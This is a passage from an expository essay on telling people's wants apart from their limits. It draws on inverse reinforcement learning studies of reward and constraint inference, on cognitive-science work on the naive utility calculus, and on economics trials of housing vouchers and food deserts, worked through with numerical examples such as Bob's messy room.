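| How they inferred the reward | Shortfall with the constraints kept | Shortfall with the constraints lifted |
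|---|---|---|
| Taking the constraints into account | almost 0 | 0.0017 |
| Ignoring the constraints | 0.010 | 0.59 |

The reward inferred by the method that ignored the constraints worked quite well while they stayed in force. It failed once they were lifted because it represented the constraints as dislikes. Testing it only in the original setting would have given little warning of this failure.

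Even the method that was given the constraints left a small error, which almost disappeared when the researchers allowed rewards only in the 20 squares along the edge. That restriction passes a rank test similar to the one for Bob's room. Without some such restriction, the inferred reward can't be relied on when the caps or dynamics change. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward carries over to every change in the caps, and to small changes in the dynamics, only if the observer has identified it up to an added constant.

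### Learning the reward and the constraints together

Liu and colleagues say in their survey that inferring rewards and constraints at the same time is relatively unexplored, and warn that combining two ambiguous problems can make the ambiguity much worse. The methods they describe all reduce the ambiguity by restricting the possible answers in advance.

Park and colleagues divide a route into segments and assume that the person is heading for a single goal in each segment. Liu and Zhu require the reward and the constraints to be weighted sums of chosen features, which lets them find a unique constraint for each reward. Jang and colleagues learn a total reward while splitting it into two parts. They attribute as much as they can to a list of features relevant to the task, and treat the rest as constraint.

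Jang and colleagues chose those features by hand, and their choice affects the split between preferences and constraints. If the list contains only walking time, the method treats Carol's dislike of mud as a constraint. If it also contains mud, the method could mistake the effect of a locked gate for a dislike of mud. Either list may be sensible for a particular courtyard, but choosing one is a normative assumption that the routes can't confirm.

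### People with different goals

A group of people who want different things but face the same constraints may provide better evidence. If Carol alone avoids the lawn, she may dislike it. If a jogger, a child with a ball and a man late for a meeting all avoid it too, a rule or a fence becomes more likely. If one person in five dislikes grass enough to keep off it, the chance that ten unrelated people all avoid it for that reason is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

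The word "unrelated" is essential here, because people with quite different goals can still share a dislike. If it rained last night, all ten may be avoiding the same mud, and the tenth person's behaviour adds almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

The survey describes two methods for inferring constraints. Lindner and colleagues (2024) do so without knowing what anybody wanted. They record totals for each person, such as the time spent in each area, and treat any mixture of the observed totals as permitted. This is sound when the constraints are caps on expected totals, because a mixture of permitted behaviours then stays within the caps. They treat everything else as forbidden, which is cautious, but Liu and colleagues point out that it may lead to poor performance on new tasks. Kim and colleagues (2023) instead assume that the analyst knows each person's reward and has a list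 of plausible constraints that includes the true one.

In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent method, MOCI, that also tries to learn the different wants. They simulated two types of walker, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, and barred both from water. The program received ten routes from each type, shuffled and without labels. It repeatedly estimated which type had produced each route, adjusted each type's preferences, and marked unvisited squares as forbidden when doing so made the routes sufficiently more probable.

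On a five-by-five grid, MOCI inferred the constraints with a mean squared error of 0.027. The error was 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method similar to Scobee and Sastry's and 0.36 for a method based on a neural network. If each wrongly classified square counts as 1, an error of 0.027 means that less than one of the 25 squares was wrong on average, and 0.25 means that about six were.

Separating the two types of walker may not have produced this improvement. When the program treated all walkers as one type, the error averaged 0.0267 over 50 runs, compared with 0.0233 for two types, and the standard deviation was above 0.03 in both cases. Learning the reward instead of assuming a fixed one may have helped more.

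MOCI also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because neither type had visited them, and the researchers warn that with too low a threshold it would also mark squares that walkers merely disliked. The water squares don't test whether MOCI can tell disliked squares from forbidden ones, because both types disliked water and were also barred from it. A harder test would include a square that everyone dislikes but may enter, and another that everyone would like to enter but can't.

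### What a final state could supply

All of these methods work from whole routes or from how often people took each action. Scobee and Sastry's method could be adapted most directly to work from a final state, since an observer can add up the probabilities of every permitted route that ends in that state, as RLSP does when it searches for a reward. Like RLSP, this requires knowing the starting state, the dynamics and the number of trips.

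If the final state records only that Carol is at her desk, the adapted method reveals almost nothing, because all three routes end there. It does much better if walking on the grass leaves footprints. After ten trips, an unmarked lawn has a probability of 1 if the lawn is forbidden and about 3 in a million if Carol only wants to save time. That favours a ban by about 355,000 to one, exactly as much as watching all ten trips would.

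But the unmarked lawn is nearly as likely, at 0.63, if Carol is free to cross and dislikes mud as much as four extra minutes. The unmarked lawn also doesn't show whether she took the path or went around the outside. A fence across a paved route would leave no trace.

In Dan's example, the state must record how many times he swam. A used towel shows that he swam, but not that he swam on 75% of days. An entry counter at the pool would give the number. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's method could use that count if the observer also knew the number of days and the cap. MOCI would need traces that distinguish one person's route from another's, which a shared lawn normally doesn't provide.

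Lindner and colleagues' method needs only totals, so it could work from electricity meter readings, for example. If the flats in a building use between 5 and 9 units a day, the method would treat 12 as forbidden. The wiring may be unable to supply 12 units, or nobody in the building may ever have wanted that much.

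## Measuring ability, effort and knowledge separately

An electrician could check whether the wiring can carry 12 units by reading the rating on the main fuse. The rating doesn't depend on what the residents want, so it is evidence about their limits alone. The meter readings depend on both their wants and their limits.

The same approach would help with Bob's room. When all his limits apply at once, the chance of a clean room is q n s(w − c), where q is the chance that he has time, n the chance that he has noticed the mess, w how much he likes a clean room and c the effort cleaning takes. A visitor who learned q, n and c from other sources would only need to infer w from the room.

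### Three questions about each feature

Those three numbers describe whether this person could have changed the feature, how much effort changing it would have taken, and whether they knew they could change it. The visitor has to consider each feature separately, because someone may control one part of a room and not another.

Suppose Fay rents a flat, and a visitor notices four things in it:

| Feature | Could she change it? | Cost | Did she know? | Evidence about her wants |
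|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown bathroom tiles | No, the lease forbids it | – | – | None |
| Spare room at 24 degrees | Yes, with a valve | A few seconds | No, the landlord's wardrobe hides the valve | None until she finds the valve |
| Broken dishwasher | Yes | £400, and she has £150 | Yes | Very little |
| Books on the floor by an empty bookcase | Yes | Ten minutes | Yes | She doesn't mind enough to spend ten minutes on it |

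Even the books give only an upper limit on how strong Fay's preference is. She may slightly prefer them on the shelf, but not enough to justify the ten minutes.

For the first question, the visitor can look at leases, building rules and dates. If the tiles are older than the tenancy, they may reflect the landlord's taste instead of Fay's. A feature may also arise without anyone's decision, like the dust on a vase. Other features can be changed by a group but not by any one member. For example, a single household can hardly change how segregated its city is, but it may be able to change its own address. To learn what the household prefers, an observer should therefore ask the three questions about its address rather than about the city's segregation.

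Work rotas, receipts, repair quotes and bank balances can be evidence of how hard it would be for someone to spare the time or money for something. A £400 quote isn't enough by itself, since the same price is trivial for one tenant and impossible for another. Similarly, an hour is harder to spare for someone who has only one free hour.

A skill test can show what someone is able to do only if they are trying. If Fay assembles a shelf badly, she may be clumsy or she may not care about the shelf. To tell which, the tester needs a task that Fay clearly wants to do well, perhaps because there is a prize.

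To answer the third question, the visitor can check what Fay could see from where she normally stands and what letters or notices she received. A letter from the landlord about the valve would be good evidence that she had the chance to know, but weaker evidence that she knew, since people don't read everything they receive.

A person's ignorance is sometimes evidence about what they want. *The importance of epistemic intentions in ascription of responsibility* considers people who could have checked whether their actions would affect others, but didn't. If checking was easy, not doing it suggests that they cared little. If it took a lot of time and effort, they may have cared but decided it wasn't worth it. So when Fay doesn't know about the valve, the visitor should also ask how hard the valve would have been to find.

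People who know someone well may already have answers to these questions, and their reactions can reveal what they think. Davis, Allen and colleagues (2025) found in *Inference from social evaluation* that people who learn only that someone was praised or blamed draw systematic conclusions about that person's capabilities and situation. If Bob's flatmates blame him for the mess, they probably think he had time to clean it. They may be wrong or unfair, so their blame is weaker evidence than his rota.

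### How accurate the answers have to be

Rough estimates of ability, effort and knowledge are often enough to tell what someone wants. Suppose that Bob's room is clean with probability 0.119, as before, that he always notices the mess, and that the effort of cleaning lowers his utility by 1. If the visitor assumes that he always has time, w is −1, so Bob seems to like the mess. But if his rota shows that he has time on only one weekend in four, he cleans on 0.119/0.25, or 48%, of the weekends when he can. Then w is about 0.9, so he likes a clean room.

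The visitor can find the sign of w without knowing the exact share of weekends when Bob has time, because w is positive whenever that share is below 44%. A rota that puts the share between a fifth and a third would therefore be enough to establish whether Bob likes a clean room, but not how much.

Measuring each limit separately can still give a wrong estimate of what someone wants if the limits are correlated. Suppose Bob has time on half of all weekends and notices the mess on half of them. If the two are independent, he can act on a quarter of weekends and w is again 0.9. But if he notices the mess only when he has time to look around, he can act on half of all weekends and w is −0.16. The visitor would need to know how often Bob had time and noticed the mess on the same weekend.

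### How ignorance imitates indifference

Someone who doesn't know about an option can behave exactly like someone who doesn't want it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* includes an example with a noodle shop and a vegetarian cafe, which we can simplify and add numbers to.

Gita likes the noodle shop's food more than the cafe's, by 3. The shop is open today, but she thinks there is only a 25% chance of that. If she walked there and found it closed, she would have to come back to the cafe, and the wasted walk would cost her 1. Compared with going straight to the cafe, heading for the noodle shop is worth

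$$0.25 \times 3 - 0.75 \times 1 = 0$$

With β = 1, she therefore heads for each place half the time. Hugo, who knows that the shop is open and likes both places equally, would do the same. We couldn't tell them apart from a record of where they eat, however long it was.

The difference matters to anyone who wants to help them. If someone told them both that the shop was open, Gita would go there 95% of the time, while Hugo would still go half the time. An observer could tell them apart without giving them this information by checking whether Gita had seen the shop's opening hours.

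When the noodle shop is closed, a false belief that it is open can make it easier to tell what someone wants, provided the observer sees their route. Someone who walks up to the shop, turns round and eats at the cafe probably wanted noodles and thought the shop was open. An observer who sees only the empty plate in the cafe learns nothing about what the person wanted or believed, because everyone would have eaten there.

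### How people weigh wants against costs

People seem to allow for costs without training in statistics. Psychologists have proposed that people assume others choose whatever gives them the most reward after subtracting its cost, an idea called the *naive utility calculus*. The theory describes how people explain each other's choices, which may differ from how they make their own.

For example, a boy takes a cracker from a low shelf although there is a biscuit on a high one. If we know he prefers biscuits, we can infer that he has trouble climbing. If we know he climbs well, we can infer that he prefers crackers. If we know neither, his choice doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

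Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2015), in *Children's understanding of the costs and rewards underlying rational action*, report that children can infer how hard actions are for people from what they like, and what people like from how hard actions are for them. They also found that children can design informative tests of constraints they can't see. In the example, one could test whether the boy can climb by putting a biscuit on the high shelf and nothing on the low one, but only after finding out that he likes biscuits. To test his taste, one would put both foods on the low shelf.

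Some of this ability appears even earlier. *Toddlers Prefer Agents Who Help Those Facing Harder Tasks* describes a study in which 10-month-old infants inferred how much someone valued a goal from how steep a hill that person would climb to reach it. *The naïve utility calculus* compared people's numerical judgements with those of a computer model that infers costs and rewards together. The model matched people's judgements better than one that infers only a goal.

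### Inferring a goal from crumbs

In these studies, the observer usually sees what somebody chose. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger) tested what people can infer from only the scene somebody left behind. 40 American adults saw 23 room plans, each a seven-by-seven grid with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners and a small pile of cookie crumbs. Some rooms also had walls in the way. The participants judged which door the person had come through and which corner they were heading to.

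Participants' answers correlated at 0.94 with those of a program that reconstructs the possible routes. The program gives more weight to efficient routes and assumes that the person was equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the way. A simpler statistical model, based on the distances between the crumbs, the doors and the goals, reached a correlation of only 0.49 for the goals, even though the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers.

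Another 40 adults drew the route they thought the person had taken. The doors and corners in these drawings correlated at 0.89 with the first group's judgements, which suggests that people imagine the missing actions. A third group of 40 saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two people had been there. Their judgements correlated at 0.76 with the program's, but with only 15 rooms the uncertainty was large, from 0.43 to 0.91.

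But the participants could see every wall, and the instructions told them the person went directly to one of the three goals. The experiments therefore show how well people infer wants when they already know the limits. The program also assumes the person knew the room perfectly. Lopez-Brau and colleagues leave it to later work to model people who know only part of their surroundings and might have crossed the room just to see what was there.

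Traces can sometimes provide evidence about the limits too. Lopez-Brau and colleagues cite studies in which preschool children judged how hard a block tower was to build, and inferred what somebody had known from how that person had searched an area. Someone who opened one drawer after another, for instance, probably didn't know where to look. But some attempts leave no trace. Children of the same age understand that lifting an upturned cup of rice will probably scatter some grains, while lifting one with a few large stones in it may leave no sign. So the absence of a trace doesn't show that nobody tried to change something.

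### Learning what people believe from goals we already know

A computer can look for people's mistaken beliefs by starting with cases where their goal is not in doubt. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a two-step method for this. First, people attempt tasks whose rewards the researchers know, and the program searches for the beliefs about how their actions affect the world that would make those actions sensible. It then keeps those beliefs fixed and infers what the same people want in new tasks.

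Observing a person on one task with a known goal isn't enough to tell what they believe their actions do. They might believe that every action leads straight to the goal, which could explain whatever they did. The researchers therefore used several tasks with different goals but the same dynamics, so that a single set of beliefs had to fit all of them. They also tried restricting the beliefs to outcomes that are possible in the real world.

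In a simulated grid, a standard method that assumed agents' beliefs were correct failed to learn the rewards of agents with false beliefs. The two-step method recovered those rewards accurately. A third method, which tried to learn beliefs and rewards at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

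They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most attempts failed. The program inferred that the players were acting as if the game ran more slowly than it did. It then replaced each action with one whose real effect was close to the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, the players landed successfully significantly more often, and their average agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

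This shows that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Someone who knew the true speed but had slow reactions might play the same way, and the help would suit them too, since it slowed the spacecraft by 30% on average. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility, that people may know the real dynamics but find them too complicated to plan with. If the players were mistaken about the speed, telling them the real one might be enough, but if they had slow reactions, they would need a slower game.

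The method also assumes that people's beliefs stay the same and that they act nearly as well as those beliefs allow. If a player was careless, the program would have to explain the carelessness as a false belief.

The same idea could help explain why Alice uses the product that dulls her floor. If she also used it on a table she was about to sell, which she would obviously want to be shiny, it would be much more likely that she was wrong about what the product does than that she liked dull floors.

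Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use a different kind of data. They model people who compare short pieces of a robot's behaviour. Each piece gets a score that adds the rewards within it to the person's own estimate of what will follow:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

Suppose a person wants a robot to reach treasure on the right, but wrongly believes that it will reappear on the right if it leaves the grid on the left. They may then prefer that it move left. A program that assumes the person's beliefs are correct would infer that they want the robot to be on the left. A program that learns r and V separately can attribute the preference to what the person expects to happen next. Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under certain conditions, the learned reward is correct even though the person's expectation is wrong.

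One of those conditions is that the person expects the effects of each piece of behaviour to fade in the long run. If they think one move would trap the robot forever, the proof doesn't apply. The method also needs comparisons between pieces of behaviour, which we can't get from the state of a room.

### Temptation as a limit

False beliefs aren't the only reason people may not get what they want. The noodle shop example comes from a model that also allows for temptation. In another of its examples, a walker sets out for the vegetarian cafe, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. The model explains this by hyperbolic discounting, as with the unused gym card. A walker who foresees the temptation takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

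Evidence about knowledge seems to affect how people explain these walks. In one experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew about all the restaurants and had chosen the cafe twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. In another, 71 people who got no such information wrote their own explanations, and they mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The two experiments differed in other ways, so the information about knowledge may not account for the whole difference.

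To estimate all this from a few walks, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* assumes that every departure from the best choice comes from a false belief, hyperbolic discounting or random error, and assigns a prior probability to each. When a walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once, the model gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the cafe. This probability is higher if the prior makes large random errors less likely. A model without hyperbolic discounting would infer a preference for donuts from the same walks.

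If the real reason isn't on the list, the model will attribute the behaviour to a reason that is. Someone who stopped for donuts because a friend had asked for some would look weak-willed. Treating the donuts as a lapse and the cafe as what the walker really wanted is also a normative assumption.

The experiments can't show which model is right about real people, because they compare the models' conclusions with human judgements of an imaginary walker. Those judgements were also almost evenly split. Of the 50 people who saw the three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

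### Limited attention

Attention is harder to estimate alongside the reward because choices between pairs of options can't separate the two without further assumptions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* shows that the choices reveal the rewards up to a common scale if people pay equal attention to every pair and don't favor a default option.

Assuming that people give every comparison equal attention, when they don't, can put the options in the wrong order. In the paper's example, options A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose that people find it easy to compare B with C but hard to compare A with either, so they choose A over B 52.5% of the time, A over C 52.5% and B over C 62%. The majority chooses the better option in every pair. But with equal numbers of comparisons, the standard method estimates the values as about 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C. It ranks B first because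 it treats the narrow majorities for A as a sign that A is only slightly better.

A nearly even split can therefore mean that two options are about equally good, or that people couldn't easily see the difference. Decision times may help tell these apart. The paper analyses 31,854 decisions by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew the right answers. The average decision took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken gave some information about the size of the difference, but a single choice gave almost none.

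Eye movements can provide more direct evidence of what people noticed. In the same data, each extra second looking at one bar was associated with about as large a rise in the odds of choosing it as a full-step increase in its quality. This doesn't prove that looking changed the choice, because people may look longer at what they are already inclined to pick. The task also didn't involve wants. But for the shopper who bought the expensive peanuts, an eye tracker could at least show whether they ever looked at the cheaper pack.

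## Comparing people, places and times that face different limits

Even without a rota, receipt or eye tracker, the visitor can compare Bob's room before and after one of his limits changes. The visitor can also compare it with the rooms of similar people who have more time or find cleaning easier. If wants stay the same while limits differ, the difference between the rooms shows how much the limits mattered.

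### Which changes separate the explanations

The three Bobs in the cost version of the messy room differ in how much they like a clean room (w) and in what cleaning costs them (c). Suppose someone makes cleaning easier, either cutting its cost by 2 or removing the cost altogether. The chance of a clean room becomes:

| Bob (w, c) | Now | Cost cut by 2 | Cost removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
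| (−1, 1) | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.269 |
| (4, 6) | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.982 |

(For the second Bob, a cut of 2 makes cleaning slightly enjoyable.)

Cutting the cost by 2 makes every Bob clean about four times as often, so the visitor still can't tell which Bob lives there. Removing the cost gives three different answers, because they then depend only on w.

The rank test gives the same result. The first row of the derivative matrix was (0.105, −0.105). Cutting the cost by 2 adds the row (0.25, −0.25), which is a multiple of the first, so the rank stays at one. For the first Bob, removing the cost adds (0.197, 0), and the rank rises to two. A change in limits is informative when the rival explanations predict different responses to it, whatever the size of those responses.

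The visitor doesn't always have to remove the burden of cleaning completely. Suppose cleaning takes four hours, the burden is proportional to the hours, and a better vacuum cleaner saves one of them. Each Bob's burden falls by a quarter, and the probabilities become 0.223, 0.148 and 0.378. But if part of the burden is the effort of getting started, the vacuum cleaner doesn't reduce that part. The visitor will then underestimate the total burden, and therefore how much Bob wants a clean room.

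In the availability version, one Bob always has time but dislikes a clean room (w = −2); the other likes a clean room (w = 2) but has time on only 13.5% of weekends. If both get every weekend free, the first Bob's room is still clean with probability 0.119, but the second's is clean with probability 0.881.

A change in what someone wants can also help, as the promise of a treat did in this version. If the treat were worth 6 instead of 1, a Bob who always has time would clean with probability 0.982, while a Bob who is seldom free would clean with probability at most 0.135. Bob's response would therefore show how often he has time.

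### The exclusion restriction

All these comparisons rely on an *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that some factor changes people's limits but not their wants, or the reverse. The free weekends must give Bob more time without changing how much he likes a clean room, and the treat must make a clean room worth more to him without giving him more time.

Suppose Bob's free weekend is a public holiday, when his mother always visits, and her visit makes a clean room worth 4 more to him. The Bob who dislikes clean rooms then goes from w = −2 to w = 2 and cleans with probability 0.881, the same as the Bob who had lacked time. A visitor who forgot about the mother would conclude that Bob had always wanted a clean room.

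The visitor can't detect this mistake from the rooms, since both explanations predict 0.881. The visitor has to know why the weekend became free. If Bob's employer dropped the weekend shift because it lost an order, the assumption is fairly safe, since the employer's orders have nothing to do with how Bob feels about his room.

### Learning a reward from several environments

AI researchers have worked out how much an observer could learn by watching the same agent in different environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) describe an agent that always takes the shortest route through a maze to square x. It may want only x, or also get a smaller reward from square y, which lies on the way. Its behaviour fits both explanations, but moving the walls can show which is right. If x is now at least 11 steps away and y at most 4,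 and the agent goes to y and stays there, y must be rewarding too. The distances also show something about how the two rewards compare.

Some ambiguity remains no matter which mazes the observer tries. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes what a perfectly rational agent does. The observer also cannot rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything and just happened to behave this way.

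An experimenter who could set the dynamics at will would need few experiments to learn everything else. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states, halving the number of candidates for the best state with each experiment, and then finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the worst state or the best. By adjusting the odds, the experimenter finds where that state lies between the two. Each experiment can test all of these states at once, so with 1,000 states and a required accuracy of one part in a thousand, about thirty experiments would be enough.

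Nobody can rearrange a real home that freely, so Amin and Singh also consider an experimenter who has to choose from a fixed list of environments. One simple rule is to pick the environment guaranteed to rule out the most remaining rewards. They prove that this rule does nearly as well as the best possible plan, though it may need somewhat more experiments. They also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which the largest reward was 10. The best method that used only one maze had an error of more than 5 on its worst square.

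Two environments can be enough if the person is Boltzmann-rational, because an observer can infer the scale of her reward from how often she makes mistakes. In the hallway, Alice went round a clean carpet with probability 0.97 whether she liked a clean carpet (the original reward) or only hated making the first mark (the shaped one). Now suppose a cleaner removes any mark overnight, and Alice knows this. Her route no longer affects tomorrow's carpet, so only today's reward matters. She goes round with probability 0.88 under the original reward (2 for going round against 0 for crossing) and 0.98 under the shaped one (2 against −2). Someone who looked at the carpet every evening could eventually tell which reward Alice had.

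Cao and colleagues give the general condition. Each environment on its own leaves a potential undetermined, so some changes to the reward are undetectable in the first environment and some in the second. The observer needs to know whether any change is undetectable in both. Write Φ, γ and E for the potential, discount factor and expectation in the first environment, and mark those of the second with a tilde. The two environments are *value-distinguishing* if

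$$\Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde\Phi(s) - \tilde\gamma\, \tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde\Phi(s') \mid s,a]$$

can hold for every state and action only when at least one of the potentials is constant. The two policies then determine the reward up to an added constant.

Environments can meet this condition and still be too similar to be useful in practice. In the hallway without a cleaner, two different discount factors are enough in theory. But if they are 0.50 and 0.49, the two rewards predict the same behaviour at 0.50 and nearly the same behaviour at 0.49, with probabilities of 0.964 and 0.967. Detecting that difference would take roughly 20,000 trips starting on a clean carpet. Cao and colleagues warn that estimation errors make this sort of problem important.

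Both results assume that the observer and the person know the limits in every environment. If nobody told Alice about the cleaner, she would still go round with probability 0.97. This is much closer to 0.98 than to 0.88, so the observer would choose the shaped reward even if the original one were correct.

### When the choice set is hidden

An observer who doesn't know people's choice sets can sometimes infer them by watching the same people choose several times. Aguiar and Kashaev (2019) give a shopping example in *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets*. If many people buy a product but each buys it only occasionally, most people probably consider it and usually prefer something else. If only a few people buy it but they buy it often, probably few people consider it, and those who consider it like it.

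For example, suppose every tenant in one building can clean and does so in 11.9% of weeks. In another building, only 13.5% of tenants can ever clean, and they do so in 88.1% of weeks. On any single visit, about 12% of rooms are clean in both buildings. But over three visits, 9.2% of rooms in the second building will be clean every time, compared with 0.17% in the first.

Aguiar and Kashaev prove that such records can reveal both the choice sets and how people choose from them, under these conditions:

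- Each person makes at least three choices, from a choice set that stays the same.
- People sometimes choose every option in their choice set.
- Among people with the same choice set and the same observed characteristics, one choice gives no information about the next.
- Different choice sets lead to sufficiently different patterns of choice.

Repeated visits help only if each tenant's choice set stays the same. If every tenant in the second building instead had time on a random 13.5% of weekends, only 0.17% of rooms would be clean on all three visits, the same share as in the first building. Repeated visits therefore don't help with the original availability version, in which Bob's free time varies from week to week.

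The third condition is hard to accept for tidiness. Repeated visits don't show whether tenants who never clean are unable to or detest it, so the method would treat a lasting dislike as a missing option. Aguiar and Kashaev extend their result to cases where one choice affects the next, which requires at least five choices per person, but the extension doesn't allow for lasting differences in taste between people with the same options.

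The last condition holds if the possible choice sets are nested. For example, anyone with a car can reach every restaurant that a cyclist can, and a cyclist can reach every restaurant that a pedestrian can. It also holds if each choice set contains an option found in no other, as when each shopper considers only the store's own brand and one favourite. Without such restrictions, 2Y + 1 choices per person are enough for Y options, so 21 choices are enough for ten options. When Aguiar and Kashaev applied the method to American purchases of breakfast cereal, they found that choice sets varied a great deal between households, and that ignoring this variation distorted estimates of how buyers respond to prices.

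They also use an exclusion restriction to learn how people would choose from more of the possible choice sets. They suggest using prices, which affect what people can afford, and advertising, which affects which products they know about. Advertising is the more doubtful example, because an advert can also make people want a product.

### Why families live where they do

In and around Seattle, about three quarters of families who receive government housing vouchers live in areas where poor children's later incomes have been below the local median. The families may like these areas because relatives or work are nearby. They may not know what other areas offer, or may be unable to find a landlord there who will take them. All three explanations are consistent with where the families live.

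*Creating Moves to Opportunity* (Bergman, Chetty and colleagues, 2024) tested them with a randomised trial. In its first phase, 425 families received vouchers on the same terms, and about half, chosen at random, also got help with their search. Staff spent around six hours with each family. They helped with rental applications, found homes, approached landlords and gave families an average of about $1,060 for deposits and fees. Families could use their vouchers anywhere in the region, but the help was only for moves to "high-opportunity" areas, roughly the third of areas where poor children had later done best.

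Without help, 15.4% of families moved to a high-opportunity area. With help, 53.2% did. A second phase, with 287 families, tested parts of the programme separately:

| What families received | Extra share moving to a high-opportunity area | Cost per family |
|---|---|---|
| Information and money | 8.9 points (could be chance) | $340 |
| The same, with limited help searching | 13.8 points | $630 |
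| The full programme | 40.8 points | $2,690 |

Bergman and colleagues conclude that many low-income families have no strong preference for staying in low-opportunity areas. The evidence for this is good, because families were chosen for help at random, so those with and without it should have wanted much the same things. The money doesn't explain the result. Families who got only information and money were offered nearly a month's income towards moving to a higher-opportunity area, but few more of them moved there than in the comparison group.

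The trial doesn't show how many families would choose a high-opportunity area if they could get the same help anywhere, because a family that didn't mind where it lived would tend to go where the help was. The staff may have changed what some families wanted as well as what they could do. Still, three years later 58.6% of the families offered help lived in high-opportunity areas, compared with 22.4% of the others. In interviews after their moves, 64.2% of the helped families were very satisfied with their new neighbourhood, compared with 45.5% of the others. So it's unlikely that many had been talked into moves they regretted, although some may have stayed because moving again is expensive.

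### Why poorer households eat less healthily

Poorer neighbourhoods in the United States have fewer supermarkets, and their residents buy less healthy food. In *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019) studied how much of the difference in diet comes from the shops. They used grocery records from about 61,000 households a year and scored each household's purchases with a version of the government's healthy eating index. The richest quarter of households scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the poorest quarter.

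The first analysis covered 6,721 supermarket openings between 2004 and 2016. Households bought food from new supermarkets nearby, but mostly in place of food from other supermarkets, and their diets hardly changed. For poorer households, one opening raised the diet score by at most about 0.02. The gap in score between richer and poorer households is 0.56, and richer households have on average only 0.44 more supermarkets in their postal area. Access to supermarkets therefore explains at most 0.02 × 0.44/0.56, or about 1.5%, of the gap.

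This small effect makes sense because distance wasn't preventing most people from using supermarkets. Even households with no supermarket in their postal area bought 85% of their groceries at supermarkets.

Allcott and colleagues then estimated what households would buy if prices and products changed. Prices may differ between towns because tastes differ, so they relied on price differences that arise because some chains can supply certain foods more cheaply than others can. If one chain can supply apples cheaply and another can supply pizza cheaply, apples will be relatively cheap in towns where the first chain dominates. The exclusion restriction is that these price differences are unrelated to unobserved differences in residents' tastes. In support of this, the price differences were unrelated to tastes predicted from residents' demographics, and controlling for location and income changed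 the results little. But neither check can rule out a link with tastes that the data don't capture.

In the model, giving the poorest quarter of households the prices and products available to the richest quarter would close only about 10% of the gap. Allcott and colleagues attribute the other 90% to differences in demand.

In this calculation, "demand" covers everything except the shops' products and prices, including time to cook, knowledge about food and habits formed over years, so it would be a mistake to read it as "what people want". Allcott and colleagues' own results support this objection. Differences in nutrition knowledge statistically account for about 14% of the differences in preferences between income groups, and education accounts for another 20%. In the terms of the messy room, the study measured the limit set by shops well and found that it mattered little, but it did not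 separate w from most of the other limits.

The housing trial shows how the word could mislead. A similar model of housing that counted only rents and vouchers as limits would treat the difficulty of finding a landlord as a preference for poorer neighbourhoods.

Some decisions don't require separating wants from the remaining limits. Allcott and colleagues estimate that $11 billion a year in subsidies for healthy food would lead low-income households to buy groceries as healthy as those of high-income households. This prediction requires knowing how households respond to prices, but not whether they buy little fruit because they dislike it or because they have no time to shop.

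### How the comparisons can mislead

People often choose their limits. Suppose everyone in a town has time to clean. Half the people like clean rooms (w = 2) and take jobs with free weekends, while the other half dislike them (w = −2) and don't mind working weekends. A visitor will find clean rooms in 88.1% of the first group's homes and 11.9% of the second's. The visitor would find the same figures if everybody liked clean rooms and the weekend workers were seldom free.

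Bergman and colleagues prevented this kind of sorting by choosing at random who got help. Allcott and colleagues couldn't assign families to neighbourhoods, so they compared households' diets before and after more than 20,000 moves. Diets shifted towards those of the new area, but so little that neighbourhoods could explain at most 2 to 3% of the gap in diet between rich and poor. Some households may have moved because they had already decided to live differently. Allcott and colleagues argue that this would probably exaggerate the effect of neighbourhoods, so it would not undermine their conclusion that the effect is small.

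Shop owners also choose where to open. A grocer may avoid an area because few people there buy vegetables, in which case the lack of vegetables in local shops is partly a result of what residents buy.

Over longer periods, limits can change what people want. A household that has had little fresh food for ten years may have learned to like what it could get, which is called an adaptive preference. If fresh food then becomes available and the household ignores it, this shows what the household wants now, but not what it would have wanted if it had always had better shops. Allcott and colleagues followed households for only a few years after a move. They cite research by Hut, who found similarly small effects soon after a move but a stronger association with local eating habits in the long run. Tastes may have adapted slowly, or people may have taken years to learn where to shop and what to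 cook.

Removing one limit may also have little effect because others remain. Suppose Bob likes a clean room (w = 2), has time on 36.8% of weekends and, independently, notices the mess on 36.8% of them. His room is clean with probability 0.368 × 0.368 × 0.881, or 0.119. If he gets every weekend free, the probability rises only to 0.324, because he still often fails to notice the mess. A visitor who thought time was his only limit would then infer that w is −0.73, meaning that Bob mildly dislikes a clean room.

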